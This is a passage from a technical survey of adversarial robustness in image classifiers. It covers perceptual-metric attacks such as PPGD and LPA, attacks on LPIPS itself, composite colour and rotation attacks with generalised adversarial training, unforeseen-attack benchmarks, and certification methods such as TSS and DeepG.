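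Choosing the closer of two versions is a different task from noticing a change. In a second test, people saw two patches for a second each and said whether they were the same. Metrics that did well on the first test also did well on this one, with a correlation of 0.93. But neither test used distortions designed to exploit a metric's mistakes.

### Two attacks with an LPIPS budget

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) replace the pixel norm with LPIPS. The attacker may change the image in any way that keeps $d(x,x') \le \varepsilon$. On images from five existing attacks, pixel norms gave very different distances for noise, recolouring and warps, while LPIPS gave similar ones. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover all of them, whereas a pixel-norm limit large enough to allow a warp would also allow very heavy noise.

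Their version of LPIPS leaves out the fitted weights and takes the square root of the total. The two-feature example would score √(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.28, instead of 0.05, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

An LPIPS budget is harder to search than a pixel budget. Under L∞, the best small step follows the sign of the gradient, and pulling an image back inside the budget only requires trimming each pixel value. Under LPIPS, both tasks involve a neural network. The first of the two attacks, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), uses steps in the direction

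$$\delta \;\propto\; (J^\top J)^{-1}\, \nabla L ,$$

where $\nabla L$ tells how much each pixel value would raise the victim's loss, and $J$ records how much each pixel value moves the LPIPS features. Suppose that raising either of two pixel values would help the attack equally, but that the first moves the features twice as far. The matrix $J^\top J$ then has the entries 4 and 1, and the step changes the first value only a quarter as much as the second. PPGD spends its budget where a change does the most damage for the least LPIPS distance. The exact calculation is too expensive for a photograph, so the program approximates it, and after each step it pulls the image back if it has left the budget.

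The second, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'} \; L(x') - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - \varepsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows outside it. The program starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and multiplies it by ten after each round that ends outside the budget, for up to five rounds. If the image is still outside at the end, the program pulls it back inside.

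The features can come from the model under attack or from a separate network. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet for most of their tests, so that the same limit on distance applied to every model they attacked.

### What viewers noticed

They tested the two attacks on people, along with five others at three strengths each. The five others were L∞, L2, stAdv (the local warp), ReColorAdv (the modest recolouring) and an attack that alters the numbers stored in a JPEG file. Online participants saw an ImageNet photograph and its altered version for one second each, in random order, with a quarter-second blank screen in between. They then said whether the two were the same. When the images were identical, they answered "different" 4.1% of the time.

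The table gives the share of altered pairs that participants called different, and the victim's error rate:

| Attack | Small: noticed | Errors | Medium: noticed | Errors | Large: noticed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4, 8 out of 255) | 7% | 30.4% | 11% | 44.3% | 39% | 55.7% |
| L2 | 8% | 40.6% | 12% | 59.0% | 51% | 88.5% |
| JPEG | 6% | 19.5% | 16% | 25.2% | 51% | 44.0% |
| stAdv | 8% | 28.1% | 17% | 34.7% | 37% | 55.4% |
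| ReColorAdv | 14% | 14.8% | 42% | 30.8% | 75% | 71.1% |
| PPGD (0.25, 0.5, 1) | 7% | 47.9% | 9% | 68.6% | 25% | 91.8% |
| LPA (0.25, 0.5, 1) | 14% | 76.5% | 27% | 98.4% | 45% | 100% |

ReColorAdv's medium strength is 0.06, the bound its inventors used when they called its changes imperceptible. Participants noticed 42% of these changes, or about 40% after allowing for false alarms. They could compare the two versions only briefly, but the comparison means this result doesn't show whether someone who saw only the recoloured picture would suspect anything.

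Across the attacks and strengths, the average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of changes that people noticed. L2 did worse than even LPIPS computed with an untrained network, whose features are random. The 0.94 correlation is strong, but it is based on averages over many pictures, so it doesn't mean that LPIPS can be used to predict in which individual pictures people will notice the change. SCOOTER's picture-by-picture comparison found much lower correlations for every automatic measure tested.

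At similar visibility, LPA was the strongest attack. Participants noticed 14% of the changes from both the small LPA and the small ReColorAdv, but the models' error rates were 76.5% under LPA and 14.8% under ReColorAdv. Laidlaw and colleagues call these figures success rates, but they match 100% minus the attacked models' accuracies, so they include mistakes on untouched pictures. Without those mistakes, LPA succeeded on roughly 69% of the pictures and ReColorAdv on roughly 5%. Among the five older attacks, L2 was the strongest for its visibility.

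Each attack was tested on a different network, one trained to resist that attack, so part of the gap could come from differences in how well each kind of training works. But LPA also did best when all the attacks were tested on the same network.

### Training against the LPIPS budget

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with the budget measured by LPIPS instead of a pixel norm. Because running LPA in full for every training image would take too long, PAT uses a faster version that raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 during a single run. This version never brings the image back within the budget, so some training images exceed it. PAT can take its LPIPS features from AlexNet or from the network being trained. When it uses the latter, the distance changes as the network learns.

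The test attacks were the five older ones, none of which PAT uses in training. The table gives accuracies in per cent on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, at the medium strengths from the human study. The "all five" column counts a picture only if the network withstands every one of the five:

| Training | Untouched | All five | stAdv | ReColorAdv | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
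| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ | 81.7 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 0.0 |
| Against L2 | 75.3 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 0.5 |
| Against stAdv | 77.1 | 0.6 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Against ReColorAdv | 90.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 32.5 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 2.4 |
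| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 25.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 1.6 |

PAT reached 32.5% accuracy against all five attacks together, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. Nearly all of this advantage comes from warps and recolouring, since the two training methods do about equally well against L∞, L2 and JPEG changes. Training against stAdv or ReColorAdv alone gave better protection than PAT against that one attack, but almost no protection against the others.

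Training with a learned distance lowers accuracy on untouched pictures by 13 to 17 points compared with ordinary training. That is a large drop, but L2 training lowers accuracy by 14 points and protects against less.

PAT's lead is smaller on CIFAR-10, where the test used four attacks. With the network's own features, PAT kept 21.9% accuracy against all four and 82.4% on untouched images. A network trained on whichever of the four attacks worked best against it did almost as well against them, at 21.4%, and slightly better on untouched images, at 84.0%, but its training included every attack in the test and took four times as long. PAT with AlexNet features reached 27.8% against the four attacks but only 71.6% on untouched images, compared with 94.8% for the ordinary network.

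PAT does not make a network resist all the changes it trains against. LPA left the best network with 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. PPGD left one PAT network with 45.2% accuracy, but this fell to 28.7% after a change in how the program pulls images back inside the budget. The five test attacks don't include rotation or the unlimited HSV colour shift, so these results don't show whether PAT helps against either.

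### Attacking the metric itself

LPIPS is built from a neural network, and attackers can fool neural networks with small changes. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took 12,227 of Zhang and colleagues' triplets, keeping only those where everyone had picked the same version as closer to the original. They then altered that version slightly until the metric ranked it as farther from the original than the other version.

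Suppose people prefer the version with an LPIPS distance of 0.20 to the one with a distance of 0.30. The attack only has to raise the first distance above 0.30, through changes too faint to alter people's preference. This worked on every metric Ghildyal and Liu tested, both traditional and learned, with standard gradient attacks and with one that changes a single pixel. Images they made with stAdv to attack the AlexNet version of LPIPS also reversed other metrics' rankings.

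A metric this sensitive to invisible changes is a problem for software that searches for copies. Someone could upload a copyrighted picture with such changes, and the software would no longer match it to the original.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for the change to each photograph that would move its LPIPS features the furthest, while altering each colour value by at most 0.05. Nearly all of the changed ImageNet-100 test photographs had an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from their originals. They take 0.5 as the point at which people can see a difference, and conclude that LPIPS was fooled.

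The conclusion is probably right, but this experiment supports it less strongly than it appears to. The value of 0.5 comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose version of LPIPS has a different scale. Participants in their study noticed only 9% to 27% of the changes made with that budget. A change of 0.05 is about 13 out of 255, and participants had noticed 39% of the L∞ changes at just 8 out of 255. Some of the high scores may therefore have been correct.

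The remedy, R-LPIPS, applies adversarial training to the metric. While the program fits the weights to human choices, an attack keeps altering one of the two distorted versions, and the program has to learn weights that still give the human answer. The table shows how often each metric agreed with people, in per cent, before and after an attack on one version with a limit of 8/255:

| Images | LPIPS | LPIPS, attacked | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS, attacked |
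|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple distortions | 74.6 | 64.2 | 70.9 | 66.3 |
| Distortions made by networks | 83.5 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 75.2 |
| Output of colouring programs | 65.5 | 58.7 | 65.6 | 58.0 |

R-LPIPS helps most with distortions made by neural networks and not at all with the output of colouring programs. The lead of R-LPIPS on simple distortions shrank from 2.1 points to 0.4 when the attack altered both versions of the image.

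Ghazanfari and colleagues also report that R-LPIPS gives low values to the images that drove LPIPS above 0.5. This alone is weak evidence, because a metric with smaller weights gives smaller values to everything. The same problem affects their new versions of PPGD and LPA, which use R-LPIPS for the budget. With a budget of 0.5, the new LPA reduced the accuracy of a PAT network from 9.8% to 0.2%, and the new PPGD reduced it from 26.6% to 4.3%. But 0.5 on the R-LPIPS scale may allow much larger changes than 0.5 on LPIPS. They describe the results as invisible based on sample pictures.

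Some metrics come with a mathematical guarantee. If a network's features can never move more than $K$ times as far as the pixels do, then

$$d(x, x+\delta) \le K\,\|\delta\|_2 ,$$

and no small pixel change can produce a large distance. *LipSim* (2023) presents a provably robust metric and compares it with R-LPIPS.

Such a guarantee prevents only one of the two errors a metric can have, a high score for an invisible change. Someone who wants to fool a classifier unnoticed needs the other error, a low score for a visible change. A metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the inequality and let any change through.

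### When an attack minimises the score

A low score is weaker evidence that a change is faint when the change comes from an attacker's search. Suppose a metric gives low scores to 90% of faint changes and, by mistake, to 5% of visible ones. In a test set with 500 of each, 450 faint changes and 25 visible ones get low scores, so a low score is right 95% of the time. Suppose an attacker then has 1,000 changes that fool a classifier, and only ten of them are faint. The metric gives low scores to nine of the faint changes and about 50 of the visible ones, so a low score is right only about 15% of the time, although the metric's error rates are the same. A low score is even less reliable when the attack minimises it, because the search leads towards the metric's mistakes.

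Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) give an example of such a mistake in *Demiguise Attack*. When they changed Carlini and Wagner's attack to minimise structural similarity loss instead of L2, it put much of its noise along the four sides of the picture. Pixels at the border probably fall into fewer of the windows that structural similarity compares, so noise there adds less to the loss, even though a viewer can still see it.

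Wang and colleagues' own attack minimises LPIPS while pushing the model towards a wrong label. They report that it makes larger changes than the L2 version, and that the changes resemble shifts in lighting and contrast. They call the changes imperceptible and support this with sample pictures. Altered lighting may well look natural to someone who sees only the new picture, but a low LPIPS score can't confirm that, because the attack was built to produce one.

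Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, approach the problem by mixing existing attacks. DASH runs ten standard pixel-based attacks on a picture, takes a weighted average of their results and passes it to the next stage, for three stages in all. It learns the weights by minimising

$$1.3\, p_y(x') + \big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big),$$

where $p_y$ is the victim's confidence in the correct label. The main version thus optimises structural similarity rather than LPIPS. These are the results for one robust CIFAR-100 network (small photographs in 100 classes). AdvAD is an attack based on a diffusion model, and the second column averages the success rate without a filter and with each of four filters that clean up the picture first:

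| Attack | Success, no filter | Success, average | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 |
| DiffAttack | 77.5% | 77.2% | 0.912 | 0.0169 |
| AdvAD | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 |
| DASH | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 |

DASH's clearest advantage is that its images survive the filters. On visual scores, it barely beats Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack, which limits only L2. On ImageNet, the older attack had higher structural similarity (0.978 compared with 0.965).

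Nafi and colleagues measure what they call "human visual imperceptibility" with structural similarity, LPIPS and the Fréchet distance. DASH optimises structural similarity as one of its objectives, so a high value shows that the optimisation worked. LPIPS is a better check because the main version of DASH doesn't use it, but it isn't fully independent, since an image that scores well on one metric despite visible changes often scores well on others. In SCOOTER, the attack that people found most visible ranked first on the combined automatic measures.

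Nafi and colleagues tested a variant of the formula that replaced structural similarity with LPIPS. The LPIPS distance got slightly worse, rising from 0.0139 to 0.0155, possibly because LPIPS values are so small that the LPIPS term had little influence on the search.

People can avoid this circularity by judging the images after the attack has optimised them, as they did for PPGD and LPA, but the result applies only to the attack they judged. At the same LPIPS budget of 0.5, participants noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. PPGD may not have used its full budget, but anyone who tested only PPGD and called 0.5 a safe limit would have been wrong about LPA.

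## Which defences work against recoloured and rotated images?

Adversarial training against pixel changes covers only a small region around each original image, and a hue shift or a rotation moves the image far outside it. Sharif and colleagues' slightly rotated images of a dog and a horse were at least nine times as far from their originals in L2 as an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. This is probably why such training gave almost no protection against the HSV colour shift or the grid of rotations and shifts.

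Training on the changes themselves works much better. This can mean using images with randomly altered colours, or making ten rotated and shifted copies of each image and training on the one the model handles worst. But each method covers only one kind of change, and an attacker can recolour, rotate and add noise to the same image.

### Six changes to one picture

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, built an attack that does this. It combines six changes:

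| Change | What the attack adjusts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | An angle added to every hue | −180° to 180° |
| Saturation | A factor for every saturation | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | An angle | −10° to 10° |
| Brightness | An amount added to every colour value | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Contrast | A factor for every colour value | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Pixel noise | Each colour value separately | Up to 8/255 (CIFAR-10) or 4/255 (ImageNet) |

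The order affects the result. Take a colour value of 0.5, a brightness increase of 0.2 and a contrast factor of 1.3. Brightness first gives (0.5 + 0.2) × 1.3 = 0.91, and contrast first gives 0.5 × 1.3 + 0.2 = 0.85. Six changes can come in 720 orders, so the attack searches for a damaging order as well as for damaging settings:

1. Apply the changes in the current order. For each one, take up to ten gradient steps on its setting, then pass the result to the next. Stop if the label changes.
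2. Keep a six-by-six table of weights that records how strongly the search favours each change at each position. Every row and column adds up to 1.
3. Build a blended image that, at each position, averages the results of all six changes according to these weights. An order has no gradient, but the weights do.
4. Move the weights in the direction that raises the model's loss, read the best order off the table, and go back to step 1, for up to five rounds.

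The table gives accuracies in per cent for three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. GAT, generalised adversarial training, is the matching defence:

| Training | Untouched | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast | Pixel noise | All but noise | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 50.9 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| Against L∞ | 62.4 | 38.1 | 58.4 | 51.0 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 33.5 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
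| GAT | 60.0 | 51.0 | 58.1 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 25.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

Apart from pixel noise, only hue does much damage to the ordinary network by itself. The five changes without noise are far worse in combination. Their separate losses add up to 47.9 points, so accuracy would be 28.2% even if no photograph failed under more than one of them. The combined attack left 20.6%, so it fooled some photographs that had resisted every single change. (It also had more attempts, which may account for part of the difference.)

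Searching for the order of the changes matters too. With random orders, the ordinary network kept 31.2% accuracy under the same five changes. Pixel noise usually works best when applied last. On the L∞-trained network, a hue shift followed by noise succeeded on 72.3% of images, compared with 64.6% for noise followed by a hue shift. When noise comes last, the search fits it to the recoloured picture, whereas a later hue shift alters noise that was fitted to the original colours.

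L∞ training made the network more vulnerable to the other five changes, even allowing for its lower accuracy on untouched photographs. They fooled the ordinary network on 72.9% of the images it had classified correctly, and the L∞-trained network on 85.6%. Adversarial training tends to make a network less confident, so a smaller change to the image may be enough to alter its prediction.

Perceptual adversarial training, which uses LPIPS to limit how much training images can be changed, did no better. On CIFAR-10, hue shifts fooled one such network on 23.0% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 14.4% for an ordinary network, and rotations fooled it on 11.8%, compared with 8.0%. All five changes together reduced its accuracy to 17.5% and the ordinary network's to 44.2%. The protection that Laidlaw and colleagues found against unseen warps and modest recolourings does not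 seem to extend to full hue shifts or rotations.

### What composite training gains and costs

GAT is adversarial training that uses the composite attack as its inner step. Hsiung and colleagues started from networks already trained against L∞ changes because training from scratch was unstable. On CIFAR-10, their best ResNet-50 had 66.6% accuracy under the five changes and 21.8% under all six, compared with 21.3% and 3.7% for an L∞-trained network.

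Much of the gain comes from searching for damaging examples. Some networks were instead trained against pixel noise as usual, on images given random colour changes and rotations in advance. The best of these kept 47.5% accuracy under the five changes, while the comparable GAT network kept 67.8%.

GAT also has drawbacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on untouched images was 82.1%, compared with 87.0% for L∞ training and 95.2% for ordinary training, and accuracy under pixel noise fell from 53.5% to 46.6%. Training on ImageNet took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

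On ImageNet, the benefit of GAT depends heavily on what the attacker does. Under a hue shift alone, the GAT network and the ordinary one were equally accurate (51.0% and 50.9%). Under rotation, saturation, brightness or contrast alone, the ordinary network was right more often, because its accuracy on untouched photographs was 16 points higher. GAT is worth this loss of accuracy only against an attacker who combines changes or adds pixel noise. Much of the loss probably comes from training on noise, since L∞ training alone lowered accuracy on untouched photographs by nearly 14 points. The paper does not include a network trained on the five other changes without noise, which would be a useful comparison.

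The single-change accuracies may also be too high. The hue search takes ten steps of at least 45°, so one run tries no more than 11 hues. The search fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 14.4% of images, about the same share as a single random hue shift did in Hosseini and Poovendran's experiment. The two experiments used different networks, but a gradient search should do better than one random guess. Trying every whole-degree hue would take only 360 evaluations per image and could well find more errors, including in the GAT network.

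Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading L∞-trained networks by their accuracy under composite attacks, once with the attacks applied in random order and once in an order found by search. Both rankings correlated only weakly with the usual ranking for pixel noise (rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.38). The researchers conclude that tests with pixel noise alone are inadequate. That is a fair conclusion from the accuracies, but the rankings are weak support for it, because the two composite rankings agreed even less with each other (0.16).

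### Attacks that the training never included

Composite training covers the six changes on its list, but attackers may use others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, set aside six attacks for testing defences and advised against training on them. The attacks were L1 changes, a smooth local warp, changes to the numbers in a JPEG file, and three that cover parts of the picture with fog, snow or a striped noise pattern. For each attack, a program searches for the version that misleads the network most.

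A score at one strength can mislead. One network trained against L2 changes looked resistant to small warps, and larger ones then showed that it was not. The benchmark therefore uses six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$ of each attack $A$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

$\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy under the attack, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that any network trained directly against that attack reached in the experiments. If a network's six accuracies add up to 240 points and the six $\mathrm{ATA}$ values add up to 375, its score is 64, meaning that it achieves 64% of what training directly against each attack would achieve.

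These are scores on ImageNet-100, with the average over the six unseen attacks in the last column. The training limits are on the 0-to-255 scale, where an L2 limit of 2,400 allows a change of about 6 to every colour value:

| Training | Accuracy, untouched | L∞ score | L2 score | Unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
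| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L2, limit 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Pixel training partly carries over to some unseen attacks. The best network reached about half the score that specialised training would give. Raising the L∞ limit from 4 to 16 improved the L∞ score by 17 points but lowered the score on unseen attacks by almost 5. A researcher who looked only at L∞ results would therefore have chosen the network that did worse on unseen attacks.

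None of the six attacks shifts hue or rotates the picture, and L∞ training either didn't help against those changes or made results worse. The score of 50.7 therefore doesn't predict how such a network would do against hue shifts or rotations.

A more recent study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), does include colour. One of its tests shifts the hue by a random amount, anywhere on the colour wheel, and another multiplies saturation by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9. Random changes like these measure how a network does on a typical recolouring, but they can miss a serious weakness, since Hosseini and Poovendran's full search fooled an ordinary network far more often than one random hue shift did.

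### Proving that no setting works

Every accuracy so far is an upper bound that a better search could lower. *Certification* is a proof that no setting within a stated range, such as any rotation of up to 30°, changes the label the network gives a particular image. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds, so it is a lower bound on the network's accuracy against every setting in that range.

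One method is *randomised smoothing*. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS* (short for transformation-specific smoothing), apply it to the setting of a transformation, such as the amount of brightness. The program makes many copies of the incoming picture, changes the brightness of each by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the network gives the winning label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$, then no brightness change smaller than

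$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For $\sigma = 0.3$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two points are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R = 0.15 \times 2.56$, or about 0.38. The label is safe against any brightness change of up to 38% of the full range.

The proof relies on brightness changes adding up. If the attacker adds 0.3 and the program then adds a random amount, the total is a random change drawn from a bell curve centred on 0.3, so the attacker can only shift the curve. In the worst case, a shift of 0.3, which is one standard deviation, lowers the winner's probability to $\Phi(1.28 - 1)$, or 0.61, and raises the runner-up's to 0.39. Both probabilities reach 0.5 when the shift is 0.38.

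In practice nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so Li and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 random copies and use a cautious lower bound, which leaves a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. The certificate applies only to the voting procedure, not to the network underneath.

Brightness changes don't always add up, because an image file can't store a value above 1. Raising a value of 0.8 by 0.3 gives 1.0, and lowering it by 0.3 again gives 0.7 instead of the original 0.8. Li and colleagues certify brightness changes without this clipping, so their certificates don't strictly cover an attacker who saves the altered picture as an ordinary file, at least when the change pushes some values past the end of the scale.

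Hue shifts add up, since turning every colour by 90° and then by 30° is the same as turning it by 120°. The *TSS* results don't include hue, but the reasoning is even simpler for hue because the colour wheel has no ends. If a program recolours each incoming picture with all 360 whole-degree shifts and takes a vote, an attacker who shifts the hue by a whole number of degrees only changes the order of the 360 versions, so the vote can't change, apart from rounding.

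Such a vote could work fairly well even with an ordinary network. If hue shifts make the network misclassify 14% of images on average, then at most 28% of images can be wrong at half or more of the hues, so the vote would be right for at least about 70%. This figure is calculated from Hosseini and Poovendran's average, not measured in an experiment, and it covers only hue. Saturation has a minimum and a maximum, so changes in it don't add up once a colour reaches grey or full strength.

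### Why rotation is harder

Two rotations of 15° don't give the same picture as one of 30°, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels. The same effect appears when a strip of pixels slides sideways. Sliding the strip 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 by one whole pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, but sliding it twice by half a pixel gives 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, because each half-pixel slide blurs the bright spot. When the attacker has already rotated the picture, the program's random rotations therefore produce pictures that it would never have made from the original, and the proof fails.

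Li and colleagues get around this by smoothing with random pixel noise, which does add up, and covering the range of angles with many small certificates:

1. Choose closely spaced angles $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_N$ across the range, and rotate the picture by each.
2. For each rotated picture, certify that the label survives any pixel change with an L2 length below $R$. The formula for $R$ is the one above, with $\sigma$ now the strength of the noise.
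3. Show that a rotation by any angle in between lands within $R$ of one of the rotated pictures.

With $\phi(x, \alpha)$ for the picture turned by $\alpha$ and $S$ for the range of angles, step 3 requires

$$\max_{\alpha \in S} \; \min_i \; \|\phi(x,\alpha) - \phi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 \;<\; R.$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $R$ is 0.64, so every rotation must lie within an L2 distance of 0.64 of one that the program has certified. To check the gaps between angles, the program measures the distance at finer steps and adds a margin for how much the picture could change between those steps. It also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, which is about a fifth of a square picture, because corners moving in and out of the frame would cause sudden jumps.

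DeepG, which Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses neither noise nor voting. It traps each pixel between two straight lines. As Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified geometric robustness*, it takes three steps to find the lower line:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a sample of angles, and fit a line that stays just below all of them.
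2. Work out the fastest rate at which the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change.
3. Use this rate to find how far the value could dip below the line between the sampled angles, and lower the line by that much.

For example, suppose the value is 0.02 above the line at the middle of a half-degree interval, and the gap can change by at most 0.1 per degree. At either end, a quarter of a degree away, the gap is at least 0.02 − 0.025 = −0.005. Lowering the line by 0.005 therefore keeps it at or below the value throughout the interval.

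The upper line works the same way. A verifier then passes all images between the lines through the network at once, tracking the lowest and highest possible score for each class. If the correct class's lowest score is higher than every other class's highest, no angle in the range can change the label.

This proof has no chance of error and applies to the network itself. However, the lines also allow pictures that no rotation could produce, because each pixel's value can vary between its lines independently of the others. The verifier can fail on such a picture even when every real rotation is harmless. Splitting the range into smaller intervals brings the lines closer together. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bent lines instead, which fit better but take longer to check.

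### Certified accuracy for rotation

Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues describe, replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The table gives certified accuracies in per cent, where TinyImageNet is a collection of reduced ImageNet photographs:

| Dataset and angles | TSS | DeepG | Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | At least 97.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
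| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 70.6 | 62.5 to 65.0 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 63.6 | 10.6 | – |
| TinyImageNet, ±5° | – | – | 18.0 |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 30.4 | – | – |

(The first TSS figure comes from a harder test with angles up to 50°.)

The methods were tested on different networks, and on 500 images for TSS but 100 for Super-DeepG, so small differences in their results mean little. Settings also affect the results. Li and colleagues report at most 85.8% for DeepG on MNIST, but it reached 98.0% when Cohen and colleagues split the rotation range into intervals of 1° instead of 6°. TSS's advantage on CIFAR-10 at ±30° is too large to dismiss on these grounds, although a finer split might narrow it.

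Super-DeepG's main gain is speed. It certified an MNIST image in 0.4 seconds, compared with 211 for DeepG, and a CIFAR-10 image in as little as 1.9 seconds, compared with about 2,390. The TinyImageNet network had no special training for rotation, so the 18% result is better than it looks, but ±5° is a narrow range. TSS is the only one of the three with a result for full-sized ImageNet photographs, and it takes roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per image.

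Certifying a network against rotation on ImageNet also lowers its accuracy. The TSS network that certified 30.4% of photographs classified only 46.2% correctly without any attack, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest rotation attacks that Li and colleagues tried, the ordinary network still got 37.0% right and the TSS network 37.8%. The guarantee therefore comes with a 28-point drop in accuracy on unattacked photographs and hardly any measured improvement under attack. More noise doesn't help, since doubling $\sigma$ to 1 lowered certified accuracy to 20.0%.

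For rotations of up to 30° on CIFAR-10, TSS certified 63.6% of images, while attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 21.4%. For brightness changes of up to 40% on ImageNet, TSS certified 70.0% of photographs and classified 72.2% correctly when they were unaltered. Attacks reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 18.4%. Some of that drop may be because pixel values were not clipped to the valid range, which can give the network values that no real image contains.

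TSS can also certify combinations of changes, provided they are specified in advance. It certified 26.6% of ImageNet photographs against a combined rotation of up to 30°, brightness change of up to 20% and very small L2 change, only 3.8 percentage points fewer than against rotation alone.

### Searching, certifying or neither

If an attack has only two or three settings, a defender can come close to proving that none of them fools the model by testing nearly every combination. A grid of 360 hues and 41 levels of saturation has 14,760 combinations, which a graphics processor can test on a small image in seconds. If the settings are whole numbers, testing every combination is a proof. For example, there are about 31,000 ways to shift a picture by up to 100 whole pixels. A method that tests every such shift certified 43.2% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 50.0% for TSS.

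Exhaustive search stops being practical when changes combine. Twenty levels each of hue, saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast give 3.2 million settings, and the 120 possible orders of applying them raise that to 384 million per image. The realistic defences against such attacks are composite training, tested with the strongest search available, or a certificate that covers a smaller combination of changes.

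Defenders can't search every content-aware recolouring or give a generally accepted certificate against them, because researchers haven't agreed on which colours count as natural. For instance, a defender could certify a network against the colour shifts that ColorFool permits, but the proof wouldn't cover the palettes of Natural Color Fool or the colours that cAdv's network generates.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to define such changes with text prompts that describe a shift in colour, style, texture or background. It certifies how far the shift can go before the model's answer changes. But it acknowledges that this kind of variation "lacks a standard quantitative ground truth", and relies partly on sample pictures to check that a prompt produces the intended shift. Defenders can still train and test against known attacks that use natural-looking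 recolouring, but the results will hold only for those attacks.
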